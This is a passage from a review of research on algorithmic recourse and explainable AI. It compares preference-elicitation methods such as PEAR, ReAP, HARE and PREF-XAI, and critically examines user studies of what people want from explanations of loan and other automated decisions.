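PEAR recommends plans, meaning sequences of actions such as "get a degree, then change jobs". The cost of an action has two parts. One grows with the size of the change, and the other depends on the current values of related features. For example, a manager may find it easier to get a raise than a junior employee does. The order of the actions matters because each action can change the cost of the next. In a small example from the paper, two actions cost 1 and 1.5 on their own. Doing the first and then the second costs 3.5, because the first makes the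 second harder. By the same formula, the reverse order costs 2.5. The designer must supply a graph of which features affect the cost of changing which others. PEAR learns the weights w, which set how strong each effect is for this user.

The system begins with a probability distribution over the possible weights. It then repeats these steps:

1. It generates plans that would reverse the decision and selects a small set of them, usually two to four.
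2. The user picks the plan they prefer.
3. The system updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, as in the two-type example.
4. It imagines that the user has carried out the first action of the chosen plan, and asks the next question from that new position. This way, it also learns about costs that arise partway through a plan.

After a set number of questions, it takes the average of the remaining weights and searches for a plan that is cheap under them.

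To select the plans in the first step, PEAR uses a measure called the expected utility of selection (EUS). For a set of plans O, this is minus the expected cost of whichever plan the user would pick:

EUS(O) = − Σ_w P(w) Σ_I P(a user with weights w picks I) × Cost(I; w)

Here I runs over the plans in the set. The paper uses an integral over the weights, but the idea is the same.

The formula requires an assumption about how people choose. PEAR's more realistic version assumes that the probability of picking a plan is proportional to e^(−λ × cost), so users often pick the worse of two plans with similar costs but rarely pick one that is much worse. For example, if λ is 1 and two plans have costs of 1 and 3, the user picks the lower-cost plan with probability 0.88.

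Suppose that, for each of the car buyer's two types, the easier of the raise and the smaller loan has a cost of 1 and the harder has a cost of 3. A question that offers both has an EUS of −(0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3), or −1.24. Suppose the bank instead offers the $10,000 raise and a $50,000 raise, whose cost is 5 higher for both types. Nearly everyone picks the smaller raise, which has a cost of 1 for one type and 3 for the other, so the EUS is about −2.03. PEAR would ask the first question, which is also the one that distinguishes the two types.

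If users never make mistakes, EUS is the previous section's expected minimum cost with the sign reversed. So the set of plans that would serve an unknown user best is also a good question to ask. Finding the best set takes too long when there are many plans, so PEAR adds plans one at a time, always choosing the one that improves the set most. For this step, it assumes that users make no mistakes, because a mathematical guarantee then limits how far the result can fall short of the best set. PEAR looks only one question ahead, so it may miss a sequence of questions that would be more informative together.

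A search program called W-FARE generates the plans. It learns by trial and error which actions tend to lead to approval, then uses this to explore a tree of possible plans. A plan earns a reward only if it reverses the decision, and the reward is smaller the harder the plan is expected to be for this user.

### How much PEAR's questions helped

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on Adult, the census data that Yadav's group also used, and on GiveMeSomeCredit, a set of credit records. Neither dataset includes information on what people find hard to change, so the researchers drew the cost graphs by hand and gave each simulated user random weights. The weights came from a mixture of six bell curves, the same kind of distribution that PEAR starts from.

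Their main measure was regret, the extra cost of the recommended plan compared with the one PEAR would have found if it had known the user's true costs. They scaled it so that 1 is the regret with no questions, when PEAR relies on average preferences, and 0 is a perfect result. After ten questions, regret was:

| | Adult | GiveMeSomeCredit |
|---|---|---|
| Four plans per question, no mistakes | 0.09 | 0.15 |
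| Two plans per question, some mistakes | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Most of the improvement came within the first few questions. Larger sets gave lower regret, whether or not users made mistakes, but they take more effort to read.

The regret figures don't support De Toni and colleagues' conclusion that PEAR's plans cost at least 50% less than plans that ignore preferences. A regret of 0.45 means that the questions removed 55% of the avoidable cost. If a perfect plan costs 100 and the plan for average preferences costs 150, a plan with a regret of 0.45 costs 122.5, which is only 18% lower than 150.

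They also compared PEAR with six methods that ask no questions and assume average preferences. This table compares the two strongest of those methods with PEAR when its simulated users make some mistakes. "Hard" users are those whose scores from the model were in the lowest quarter.

| Method | Adult: users helped | Adult: cost | Credit: users helped | Credit: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All users* | | | | |
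| PEAR | 100% | 147 | 89% | 100 |
| FARE | 90% | 286 | 86% | 162 |
| CSCF | 78% | 154 | 57% | 101 |
| *Hard users* | | | | |
| PEAR | 99% | 301 | 58% | 262 |
| FARE | 71% | 439 | 47% | 319 |
| CSCF | 25% | 383 | 13% | 191 |

FARE, the program that W-FARE extends, looks for short plans regardless of cost, and PEAR's plans cost 18% to 49% less. CSCF, an evolutionary algorithm that takes costs into account, came close to PEAR's average cost among all users without asking them any questions. However, that average covers only the people for whom CSCF found a plan, who were probably the easier cases. Part of PEAR's advantage must come from its search, since learning someone's preferences doesn't change which plans the bank would accept. The regret figures are better evidence for the value of asking, because they compare PEAR after ten questions with PEAR after none.

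The results depended only modestly on the hand-drawn graph. When the researchers deleted every link, the average cost rose from 147 to 173 on Adult and from 100 to 107 on GiveMeSomeCredit. The starting distribution may be a bigger concern. De Toni and colleagues note that it might describe small or under-represented groups badly, so their members would need to answer more questions to get equally good advice. These tests used only simulated users, but researchers have since built an interface for real users based on PEAR's approach.

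### Other questions and what they teach

PEAR's questions are about plans, and it learns a probability for every possible set of cost weights. Three later methods ask for something different or learn something different:

| Method | What the user does | What the system learns | Amount of feedback | Real people in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | Picks one of two to four plans | Probabilities for different cost weights | Up to 10 choices | None |
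| ReAP | Picks one of two end states, or has no preference | Which cost functions fit the answers | 5 or 10 choices | None |
| HARE | Compares two counterfactuals, then accepts or rejects the winner | The user's favourite so far | 30 comparisons | None |
| PREF-XAI | Ranks some if–then rules | Weights for features and rule qualities | One ranking of about 7 to 12 rules | None |

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, introduced ReAP. It doesn't need a graph from the designer. Each question shows two cases from the data that the model approved, and asks which the user would rather become. The cost of moving from x₀ to x is

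(x − x₀)ᵀ A (x − x₀)

where A is a table of numbers. Those on its diagonal say how hard each feature is to change, and the others say whether changing two features together costs more or less than changing them separately.

ReAP assigns no probabilities. It keeps every table that is consistent with the answers so far, and chooses the next question so that either answer will rule out a large share of them. For the car buyer, imagine a simple version with a single unknown number a, between 0 and 1:

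cost = a × (income change)² + (1 − a) × (loan change)²

Each change is scaled by its feature's range, as before. The bank asks whether she would rather earn $10,000 more or borrow $5,000 less. Both are changes of 0.10, so if she prefers to borrow less, a must be at least 0.5. The next question should divide the remaining range in half, at 0.75, for example by offering a choice between earning $10,000 more and borrowing about $8,700 less.

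Five such questions would narrow *a* to 1/32 of its original range. But a full table for ten features contains 55 separate numbers, so five answers leave most of them undetermined. ReAP therefore recommends something that would be acceptable even under the worst cost function that the answers have not ruled out.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ReAP with five questions to each simulated user. They compared it with FACE, which also recommends a path through real cases but measures effort by ordinary distance. Across four datasets, ReAP's paths took 4% to 32% less effort. In a separate test of single-step suggestions, ReAP's took less effort than those from Wachter's original method on three datasets and the same effort on the fourth. The simulated users' effort was calculated from random tables of the form that ReAP assumes.

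The researchers also compared ReAP with their own version of PEAR, using ten questions for each. ReAP's average path cost was 0.81 on GiveMeSomeCredit, against 0.96 for PEAR, and there was no clear difference on Adult (1.76 against 1.78). To avoid favouring either method, they gave the simulated users a cost function that fits neither, the plain sum of the scaled changes. Because this function was the same for every user, the comparison shows how well the methods work with a wrong formula, but little about how well they learn individual differences.

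*HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025) uses no cost function. It takes a suggestion from any existing method and creates a varied group of counterfactuals around it, then trims each one so that it includes no more change than the model requires. The user chooses between two of them, then between the winner and the next, until one is left. Unless the user is happy with that one, it becomes the starting point for another round.

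Kancheti and colleagues present HARE's approach as a shift from preferences about features to preferences about whole counterfactuals. This distinguishes HARE from systems that ask users to rank features, but less clearly from PEAR and ReAP, whose users also compare complete options. The argument for the shift is still good. Kancheti and colleagues imagine an applicant who would rather change her income than her credit score. A system given only that preference might tell her to raise her income from 100 to 150. But once she sees that an income of 110 and a slightly better credit score would also work, she may prefer that.

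To simulate a user, they picked a random point at which the model would approve the person, and treated it as that person's ideal. The simulated user always chose whichever option was closer to it. This table shows how far the final suggestion was from the ideal when HARE started from Wachter's method and the ideals were far from the person's current situation:

| | Adult | COMPAS | GiveMeSomeCredit |
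|---|---|---|---|
| Original suggestion | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| Candidates picked at random | 1.01 | 0.39 | 1.21 |
| 10 comparisons, one round | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 30 comparisons, one round | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 30 comparisons, five rounds | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 100 comparisons, one round | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

Random picks didn't help at all, so the gains came from the answers and not just from trying more candidates. The first ten comparisons produced 92% of the improvement that 100 produced on Adult, 55% on GiveMeSomeCredit and 40% on COMPAS. Kancheti and colleagues recommend 30 to 70 comparisons, though on Adult, going beyond ten comparisons in a single round added almost nothing. They criticise an earlier interactive method, HIP-CORE, for asking each user for more than 300 numerical ratings.

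However, a user's ideal outcome is not necessarily easy to achieve. One simulated person worked 35 hours a week, and their ideal was to work two hours and make about $17,000 from investments. HARE suggested 20.5 hours and about $12,500. Many people would like that, but few could simply choose it. HARE can keep to limits that a user states, but its tests measure how well it finds what people want, which may be quite different from what they can do.

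The fourth method extends elicitation beyond counterfactuals. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, explain decisions with rules such as "if the credit score is below 650 and the loan is above $15,000, then refuse". Dozens of rules may fit a single case, and a user may care about some features more than others, or prefer short rules. PREF-XAI asks the user to rank a few of the rules and then fits an additive utility, which is a score for each rule made by adding up

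- a weight for each feature that the rule mentions
- a weight times its support, the share of cases in the data that it covers
- a weight times its confirmation, which measures how strongly its conditions point to this decision over others
- minus a weight times its length.

Usually, many sets of weights can reproduce the same ranking. One version of PREF-XAI uses the set that separates the ranked rules most clearly, and another averages 10,000 sets that reproduce the ranking.

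In the paper's worked example, a model has classified a breast tumour as benign, and a simulated user ranks 10 of the 15 rules listed for the case. PREF-XAI uses this partial ranking to rank all 15. Its top five match the user's true top five, including two that the user had not ranked. In the full ranking, only three pairs of neighbouring rules are in the wrong order. (The paper gives a rank correlation of 0.41, but the two printed rankings have a correlation of 0.94.) The test was easy because the user had ranked two-thirds of the rules.

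The weights were much less accurate than the ranking. The simulated user cared about support and length and hardly at all about confirmation, but PREF-XAI gave confirmation a weight of 0.18 and the other two a weight of zero. Greco and colleagues say this is not a problem, because rules with high support tend to have high confirmation as well. But in cases where support and confirmation don't go together, the system would recommend the wrong rules, and any description it gave users of their own preferences would also be wrong.

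On three larger datasets about bank customers, telephone customers and home loans, PREF-XAI placed an average of 1.3 to 5.4 new rules above the user's favourite from the original ranking. Accuracy kept improving until users had ranked about 12 to 14 rules, and Greco and colleagues suggest 7 to 12 as a compromise between accuracy and effort. Again, the simulated users' preferences followed exactly the formula that the method fits, with random weights. Studies with people are left to future work.

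### What simulated users leave out

Simulations can show how quickly a method learns when users' answers fit its assumptions. They can also rule out methods, since one that can't learn from a perfectly consistent program is unlikely to do better with people. But simulated users don't misunderstand the options or become less careful after many questions, as people may.

Mistakes do more harm when the system underestimates how common they are. In the two-type example, the bank assumed that the car buyer would pick her easier option 88% of the time. Suppose she can't really tell what a raise would involve, and the true figure is 60%. Two matching answers then justify only 69% confidence in her type, but the bank would still calculate 98%. It would stop asking and make the wrong recommendation to nearly a third of such applicants.

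PEAR is the only one of the four methods whose main tests included mistaken answers, and those mistakes followed the pattern that PEAR assumes. Inconsistent answers are a more basic problem for ReAP. If a user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, there may be no cost function that fits all three answers, which would leave ReAP with none to use. Nguyen and colleagues propose ignoring a small share of the answers, but they note that standard software can't solve the resulting problem.

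HARE cannot recover a good option within a round once the user has rejected it. If 30 candidates are compared in random order and each answer is right with probability 0.88, the best candidate survives only about 24% of the time. With six candidates, as in each of HARE's five rounds, it survives about 67% of the time. In practice, mistakes would do less harm than these figures suggest, because people mostly confuse options that are about equally good. But HARE's simulated users never made mistakes, so its published results don't reflect this harm at all.

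The tests did not measure users' effort either, only accuracy. For all four methods, the researchers acknowledge that more questions or longer lists are harder on the user. Their recommended numbers, such as 30 to 70 comparisons or 7 to 12 rules, are meant to balance accuracy against effort.

In *T-COL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more lifelike by building them from language models. They gave each one a personality type, a birthday, an occupation and a writing style, and had it fill in a questionnaire that real people had also answered. They kept the 23,987 simulated users whose answers closely matched those of a real person. They then gave each one a general preference, such as wanting the option most likely to succeed, and had it choose between counterfactuals from T-COL and from older methods. The simulated users tended to favour those from T-COL.

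This is more realistic than using random weights, but the people only answered the questionnaire. In the test, the language models were given the preferences to follow, along with scores for qualities such as proximity, sparsity and how often the suggestions worked. A model needs little insight into how a person would choose to pick the option with the best score on the relevant quality.

All the methods that fit a cost function also assume that the user's costs are stable. But these costs may change, as they seem to for the applicant in HARE's example who changes her mind about income, and for the car buyer who had never thought of an older car until she saw one suggested. If seeing the options changes what people want, their early answers may describe preferences they no longer have by the end. A system that weights all answers equally would then average two different sets of preferences,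 and testing it on simulated users with fixed costs could never reveal the problem.

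## Surveys and interviews on what people want from explanations

Designers programmed the preferences of the simulated users in the previous section. Other researchers have asked people directly what they want from explanations, usually by having them choose, rank or rate samples. Most of these studies concern people who use an AI system's advice, rather than people whom a system has turned down. Some also test whether designers could guess what someone needs from who they are or their situation, without asking.

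### Which explanations people choose for which goals

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) wrote *EUCA* to help designers explain AI to people without technical training. They point out that goals differ even among people who use the same system. A house seller may want to know how to raise a model's predicted price, while an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from their own estimate.

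The researchers chose twelve kinds of explanation and background information that they thought laypeople could follow, and put each on a card. In 2019 they showed the cards to 32 adults with no technical knowledge of AI. They reported the results in more detail in *Invisible Users* (2023).

The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered four imagined uses of AI: estimating the price of one's house, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and revising for a biology exam with a tool that recognises birds. For each goal, such as checking the AI for bias, the interviewer first asked what information the participant would need. Later, the participant picked and ranked as many cards as they liked. This table shows how often they picked four of the cards for seven of the goals:

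| Goal (number of times asked) | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Similar case | If–then rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve one's own outcome (22) | 50% | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| Tell similar cases apart (14) | 36% | 71% | 29% | 86% |
| Learn from the AI (14) | 57% | 57% | 50% | 86% |
| Write a report (14) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 86% |
| Discuss the decision with others (38) | 71% | 29% | 37% | 34% |
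| Decide how far to trust the AI (38) | 45% | 18% | 39% | 42% |
| Check for bias (20) | 60% | 10% | 45% | 20% |

Counterfactuals were the most popular choice for improving an outcome, which is the goal that research on recourse addresses. But only two of 20 participants picked one to check for bias. For that, participants wanted to know whether the training data included people like them and whether the AI worked equally well for minorities, neither of which a counterfactual about their own case can show. This supports the earlier point that someone who wants to contest a decision needs different information from someone who wants to reapply.

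Feature attribution had the widest appeal. People picked it at least half the time for eight of the study's eleven goals, so it looks like a reasonable default when a designer doesn't know the user's goal. However, some of these percentages come from only 14 answers, and the goals were tied to particular tasks. For example, only the house and diabetes tasks involved improving an outcome, so the popularity of counterfactuals for that goal may partly reflect the tasks.

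The same information can also appeal to people in one format but not in another. Four participants noticed that the if–then rule and the decision tree, a branching diagram, gave basically the same information. But 86% of participants picked the rule for writing a report, and only 36% picked the tree. A system that works out which facts a user needs may still present them in the wrong format.

Participants also disagreed about how much detail they wanted. One wanted to set a threshold below which the system would hide less important features, and some asked for a plain ranking, with the numbers available on demand. Some liked to see a range for the prediction because it left room for negotiation, while others had more confidence in a single figure. Participants agreed more about advice. Those who wanted a better outcome ignored explanations that involved things they couldn't control. Some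 wanted to restrict counterfactuals to features they could change, and to limit how much those features could change. Budde and colleagues later built something similar into their system of hard constraints.

### How priorities change with the task

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience about the qualities of a good explanation, rather than its form. Each person rated the importance of twelve qualities, from 1 to 5, for several uses of an explanation. The crowd workers imagined an AI that helps with personal investments. They first did a training exercise on each quality, using film recommendations, and had to get at least half of the answers right.

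These are some of the crowd workers' average ratings:

| Quality of the explanation | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision | Adjusting the AI | Learning about the subject | Auditing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True to how the AI works | 4.12 | 4.31 | 4.38 | 4.28 | 4.78 |
| Easy to understand | 4.28 | 4.19 | 3.81 | 4.25 | 3.72 |
| Tailored to the user | 4.28 | 3.75 | 4.09 | 4.06 | 3.19 |
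| Complete | 3.69 | 3.59 | 3.72 | 4.09 | 4.19 |
| Helps the user decide what to do next | 3.88 | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.84 | 3.66 |
| Gives only necessary information | 3.12 | 2.84 | 2.78 | 3.59 | 2.62 |

People wanted a faithful explanation for every purpose, most of all for an audit. They cared less about completeness when they only wanted to make a decision. The rating for tailoring varied most, from joint first for judging what the AI can do to near the bottom for an audit. Conveying how certain the AI is and stating the explanation's own limits also scored above 4 for every purpose, though both qualities rarely feature in the research.

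The experts cared less about tailoring, which they rated 3.23 on average across the same five uses, compared with 3.88 for the crowd workers. They cared more about explanations that answer follow-up questions, which they rated 4.29 for making decisions, compared with 3.81 for the crowd workers. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer the system to take the initiative and offer the right explanation straight away. If so, users want an explanation that fits them but are less interested in the conversation that would let a system find out what fits.

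Liao's group draws on social science that treats explaining as an attempt to fill the gap between what a listener understands and what they need to understand for their purpose. Someone explaining in person can find that gap by asking questions or noticing confusion. When a system sends a single explanation, it has to be based on a guess about where the gap is.

The survey found no significant difference in experts' ratings between five applications, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis, but each expert saw only one application. With about seven experts per application, the survey could have detected only a large difference. None of the uses involved a person trying to reverse a decision about themselves, so the middling scores for deciding what to do next may not apply to the car buyer. And since people could rate everything as important, the scores don't show what they would give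 up for a clearer or more complete explanation.

A Georgia Tech study, *“Good” XAI Design*, asked 87 end-users about everyday scenarios and found that they valued comprehensibility most. Among Liao's crowd workers, it came fifth of twelve on average. The Georgia Tech study also found that contrastivity (explaining why one thing happened instead of another) may do more harm than good overall. Counterfactuals depend on such contrasts, so this finding is a reason not to make them the default for everyone. It also fits the card study, where counterfactuals were popular for only a few goals.

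### Guessing from who the user is

Lenders and software companies often know a user's age and gender, and sometimes their experience. If these facts predicted what people need from an explanation, designers could tailor explanations without asking users for more information. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 149 people recruited through Prolific.

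Participants acted as moderators for a social media company whose AI had labelled comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the system highlighted the ten words that had mattered most and showed their weights in a bar chart, a form of feature attribution. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could, and they could correct the labels and the weights. Before the task, they filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and rated their experience with AI. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the system and how well they understood it. They also took a 12-question test of their objective understanding of the system, scored out of 15.

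Nimmo and colleagues then used regression to see whether age, gender, experience or personality predicted any of the results. Almost nothing did:

- **Engagement:** no characteristic predicted it.
- **Trust:** people who were more open to new ideas trusted the system slightly less, but the model as a whole was not statistically significant.
- **Perceived understanding:** none of the characteristics predicted it in the main analyses. In a combined model, age did, but the model explained only about 5% of the differences between people.
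- **Objective understanding:** older people and more open people scored lower. An extra ten years of age went with a drop of about half a point out of 15, as did one extra point on the seven-point openness scale. Age and personality together explained about 11% of the differences.

Gender and experience with AI had no detectable effect on any of the four. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that personalising explanations by such characteristics could be a "rabbit hole".

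The study is good evidence that these characteristics are weak predictors of how people will respond to one kind of explanation. But it does not test personalisation, because everyone saw the same kind. Two groups could score equally well with bar charts even if one would have done much better with examples. To test personalisation, researchers would have to give different explanations to similar people and see whether the best one depends on who receives it.

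Participants also varied little in experience, with an average self-rating of about 3 out of 10 and nearly everyone between 1 and 4, so the study can't show how experts differ from beginners. Nimmo's group suspects that the odd result for openness is a measurement error, since the short questionnaire is known to be weak on that trait. They add that even the result for age is hard to apply, because nobody yet knows what kind of explanation would help older users more.

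Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, studied how much detail people prefer in explanations, not how well they understand them. Their online survey covered web browsers and office software rather than AI. The 58 participants took a short test of their knowledge of each kind of software, then chose from five levels of detail, each illustrated with an example about inserting images. The shortest example was a single plain sentence, and the longest mentioned image layers and custom scripts.

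How much people knew about the software was almost unrelated to how much detail they preferred, with correlations of −0.07 for office software and −0.03 for browsers. Confidence, age, gender and occupation had no significant relationship with preferred detail either. The only clear pattern was that people who knew more about office software tended to choose simpler formats, such as short text instead of video (a correlation of −0.49). This did not hold for browsers.

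A survey of this size would often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.35, so modest effects may still exist. The sample was also skewed, with 46 men, 11 women and one non-binary person, and nearly half were students. In an earlier study, Obaidi and colleagues again found only weak relationships, or none, between mood and the explanations people needed.

A larger study, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, 2022), showed 189 people three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After the car took an action such as changing lanes, participants ranked seven explanations of why it had done so. The rankings did not differ by gender, age, use of technology or how often people drove. The researchers also looked for groups of people with similar characteristics and tastes, but found nothing significant.

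People may have agreed partly because a few of the explanations were plainly bad. One method's explanation was that the car had moved to the right because it was in the left lane. Another's also included that the car would otherwise have hit something within two seconds and that the right lane was empty. Nearly everyone would prefer the second, whatever their age or driving habits. People may disagree more when all the options are sensible, as with the car buyer's raise and smaller loan.

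None of these studies shows that people all want the same thing from explanations. In the browser part of Obaidi's survey, 23 people chose the middle level of detail, 25 wanted less and nine wanted more. Age, occupation and knowledge of the software did not predict which level people chose. Finding out how much detail a particular user wants will probably require a more direct question.

### Guessing from the situation

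Perhaps a system could use what has just happened to infer which explanation a user wants. Nashed and colleagues note that scholars broadly agree people tend to ask for an explanation when something doesn't match their expectations. A surprised user might want a counterfactual, because it shows what would have led to a different result.

Jin and colleagues asked participants how they would respond to AI predictions that they expected and ones that they didn't. When a prediction was unexpected, most said they would question the AI, and most wanted an explanation to resolve the conflict. They wanted to see the key features and check whether the AI had all the information they had. Some wanted to add what was missing. Others said they would stop trusting the system or ask a human expert. When the prediction matched their expectations, participants were less interested in explanations, and one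 said they wouldn't "even waste [their] time" on them.

Their choice of cards hardly changed, however:

| Card | Unexpected prediction (46 answers) | Expected prediction (21 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 61% | 62% |
| Similar case | 54% | 57% |
| Counterfactual | 28% | 38% |
| How accurate the AI is | 43% | 29% |

Surprised people were no more likely to pick a counterfactual. The differences in the last two rows are too small to mean much with so few answers. Surprise seems to affect whether people want an explanation more than which kind they want, at least when they only imagine being surprised.

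Whether users want to change something may be a better guide to the explanation they need. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six scenes from automated homes and offices, where devices follow rules that can confuse the people inside. In one scene, a speaker was on when the participant expected it to be off. Participants ranked three options: a causal explanation ("The speaker is on because..."), a counterfactual ("The speaker would be off if...") and no explanation.

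People had no clear overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they felt a strong need for an explanation and wanted to change the situation. On average, they rated the wording of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94), but the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). Poor wording may therefore have led fewer people to choose the counterfactuals. One counterfactual, for example, clumsily described the conditions for the air conditioning to be off as a door left open for more than ten minutes and "not all windows" closed.

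At the start of the session, Trapp and colleagues also asked people whether they generally liked short or detailed explanations, and whether they wanted reasons or solutions. Those who said they liked short explanations and solutions mostly chose counterfactuals, and those who said they liked detail and reasons mostly chose causal explanations. This is not surprising, since a counterfactual is more or less a short solution, but it suggests that a designer could learn more from a quick question than from the demographic facts in the other studies.

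The participants were 17 personal contacts of the researchers, so these results are only suggestive. The scenes where participants preferred causal explanations came first, so people may have warmed to counterfactuals as they got used to them. The finding that people liked counterfactuals more when they could act on them is also hard to check. The paper gives the second scene as an example of useful advice and the fifth as one where nothing could be done. But in the printed list, the second counterfactual is that a door would be open if it were not before 8:30 a.m., which nobody can change, while the fifth is about opening doors and windows.

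Still, the smart-home study and the card study both found that counterfactuals appeal most to people who want a different result. A bank can reasonably guess that most refused applicants want one, but it can't tell from the refusal which of them would rather challenge the decision, or which changes they could make.

### What people cannot say in a survey

In most of these studies, people judged explanations they didn't need for a real task. Jin's participants looked at paper mock-ups, and Liao's rated short definitions of explanation qualities. Obaidi's group acknowledges that its participants chose a level of detail without trying the explanations in real software, and suggests letting people use each type before asking which they prefer.

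Answers also depend on how concrete the question is. On average, Liao's crowd workers rated "gives only necessary information" as the least important of the twelve qualities. But when Obaidi and colleagues offered specific formats, 45 of 57 people chose short text instructions for browsers. This difference may arise because the two surveys asked different people about different software, but it is also likely that few people object to extra information until they have to read it.

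People sometimes choose explanations that they have misunderstood. One of Jin's cards showed a typical example, which is a case that represents a whole category, such as an average bird of one species. Only seven of the 32 participants clearly understood the card, and others thought it showed a case similar to their own. It still received 94 votes across the study, more than the 82 for the counterfactual card, but the votes alone do not show that people wanted typical examples.

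People also find it hard to ask for something they have never seen. One participant looked at a graph of how house prices vary with a single feature, and suggested redrawing it with all the other features matching those of their own house. The participant probably wouldn't have thought of this good idea for a new kind of explanation without seeing the first graph.

People may be poor judges of what helps them. In Nimmo's study, how well people thought they understood the system barely correlated with their test scores (0.014). Obaidi's participants judged their own knowledge of office software and browsers much better, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.57 between their ratings and their test scores. They had probably used such software for years, whereas Nimmo's participants had spent 20 minutes with the AI. A refused loan applicant, who may see a single letter about a model they have never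 used, is more like Nimmo's participants.

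## Rating and choice studies: do standard quality measures match what people prefer?

Most recourse methods assume that people prefer small changes to large ones and few changes to many. Designers build these preferences into a formula, as proximity or sparsity, and often judge the results by the same measures. Researchers have tested the assumption more directly by showing people specific suggestions and asking them to rate each one or choose between two, to see whether they prefer the ones that score well. Choices are better at detecting small differences, but someone forced to choose may just pick the less bad option. Ratings can show that a person would follow none of the advice.

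### Ratings of advice built from people's own profiles

*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) reports the main rating study. The researchers recruited 362 people in Japan who had a paid job, had no existing loans and were interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They filled in a profile of 16 items, including their education, job title, working hours, English test score and whether they used LinkedIn. About two weeks later, they learned that an AI system had rejected the application.

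Each participant then saw five plans. Each plan showed the participant's profile next to a real person's, taken from a pool of about 3,700, and highlighted the differences. It stated that the application would have succeeded with the second profile. One plan changed the fewest features, and another had the smallest total change. The researchers picked the other three at random to cover a wide range of distances from the participant's profile. They excluded plans that would require someone to lose a degree, years of service or other experience.

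Participants rated each plan from 1 ("strongly no") to 7 ("strongly yes") on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection (acceptance) and on whether they were willing to carry it out. They also marked any changes that were impossible for them, and the researchers dropped the 72 plans that contained one, leaving 1,738 evaluations. The researchers analysed these with a regression that fits the shape of the curve to the data and gives each participant their own starting level and slope.

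Acceptance had no detectable relationship with sparsity (p = 1.00) or proximity (p = 0.35), but willingness was related to both (p < 0.001). Willingness was highest for the plans with the fewest or smallest changes, fell as the number or size of changes grew, and then levelled off. Average willingness was low, at about 2.6 (between "no" and "slightly no"), compared with 3.3 for acceptance.

Participants' comments help to explain why the two ratings behaved differently:

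| Suggested change | Features changed | Proximity | Rating | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telework 2–4 hours a day instead of 0–2 | 1 | 0.17 | Acceptance 1 | "Almost same" |
| Ten changes, including a rise from employee to president | 10 | 8.40 | Acceptance 7 | "The career is too different" |
| Work 8–10 hours a day instead of 6–8 | 1 | 0.20 | Willingness 7 | "I'd do it in a heartbeat" |
| Reach 1–3 years of service instead of 0–1 | 1 | 0.20 | Willingness 6 | "All I have to do is wait a little" |
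| Eleven changes, including going from high school to a doctorate | 11 | 9.09 | Willingness 1 | "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan" |

A tiny change is easy to make, but people may not believe that they were refused for lack of it. A long list of shortcomings can be a convincing reason for a refusal, but it is discouraging to someone planning what to change. If this pattern is general, the best explanation for someone who wants to understand a decision will often differ from the best one for someone who wants to reverse it.

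Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish the two results. Choudhury and colleagues cite the study as finding that users gave poor ratings to counterfactuals optimised for proximity and sparsity. Some participants did find such plans unconvincing as reasons, but on average people were more willing to carry them out than any others.

### A hidden rule about income

The acceptance result is weaker evidence against the standard measures than it looks, because of how the rejections worked. The imaginary bank's only rule was to refuse any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's annual income. Everyone had asked for a third of their income, so it refused them all. Participants never learned the rule, and income was not one of the 16 items in the profile.

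Tominaga and colleagues deliberately left income out of the profiles, because otherwise every plan would have recommended a raise and they could not have tested other changes without one. They built each plan from the profile of someone who earned at least a third more than the participant. The plan listed every difference between the two people except income.

The participant who gave the teleworking plan the lowest possible rating was right, because two more hours of telework a day would not have satisfied the bank's rule. Becoming a company president probably would have, since presidents earn more. Larger plans were therefore closer than smaller ones to the true reason for the rejection. People may well like small, simple explanations when those are true, but in this study their justified doubts about the smaller plans could have cancelled out that preference.

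The rule is less of a problem for the willingness result. People who doubted that a small change would work were presumably less willing to make it, so with believable advice the smallest plans might have led by even more. However, the questionnaire's wording may have exaggerated their lead. It told participants that the AI proposed plans with "minimal change costs", although three of the five were random. Anyone who read this above a list of eleven changes may have been annoyed and rated the plan lower than they would have otherwise.

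Besides indifference, at least two things could explain the flat part of the willingness curve. One is the rating scale, on which someone who answers "no" to a plan with six changes can go only one point lower for a plan with twelve. The other is the distance formula, which counts any switch between two categories as 1 and scales all other changes so that the largest possible one is also 1. Starting to use LinkedIn therefore counts as much as rising from employee to president. Among plans with many changes, differences in total distance may be a poor measure of differences in effort, so it would be surprising if willingness followed distance closely.

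Some systems use questions similar to the one about impossible changes to set hard constraints. Only 4% of the plans contained a change that the participant marked as impossible, even though many plans included ten or more changes and the average participant didn't want to carry them out. The English version of the question is worded negatively ("Is it impossible for you..."), so some people may have answered the opposite of what they meant. But it is also plausible that people call very few changes impossible. A system that excluded only those changes would still recommend many that people will not make.

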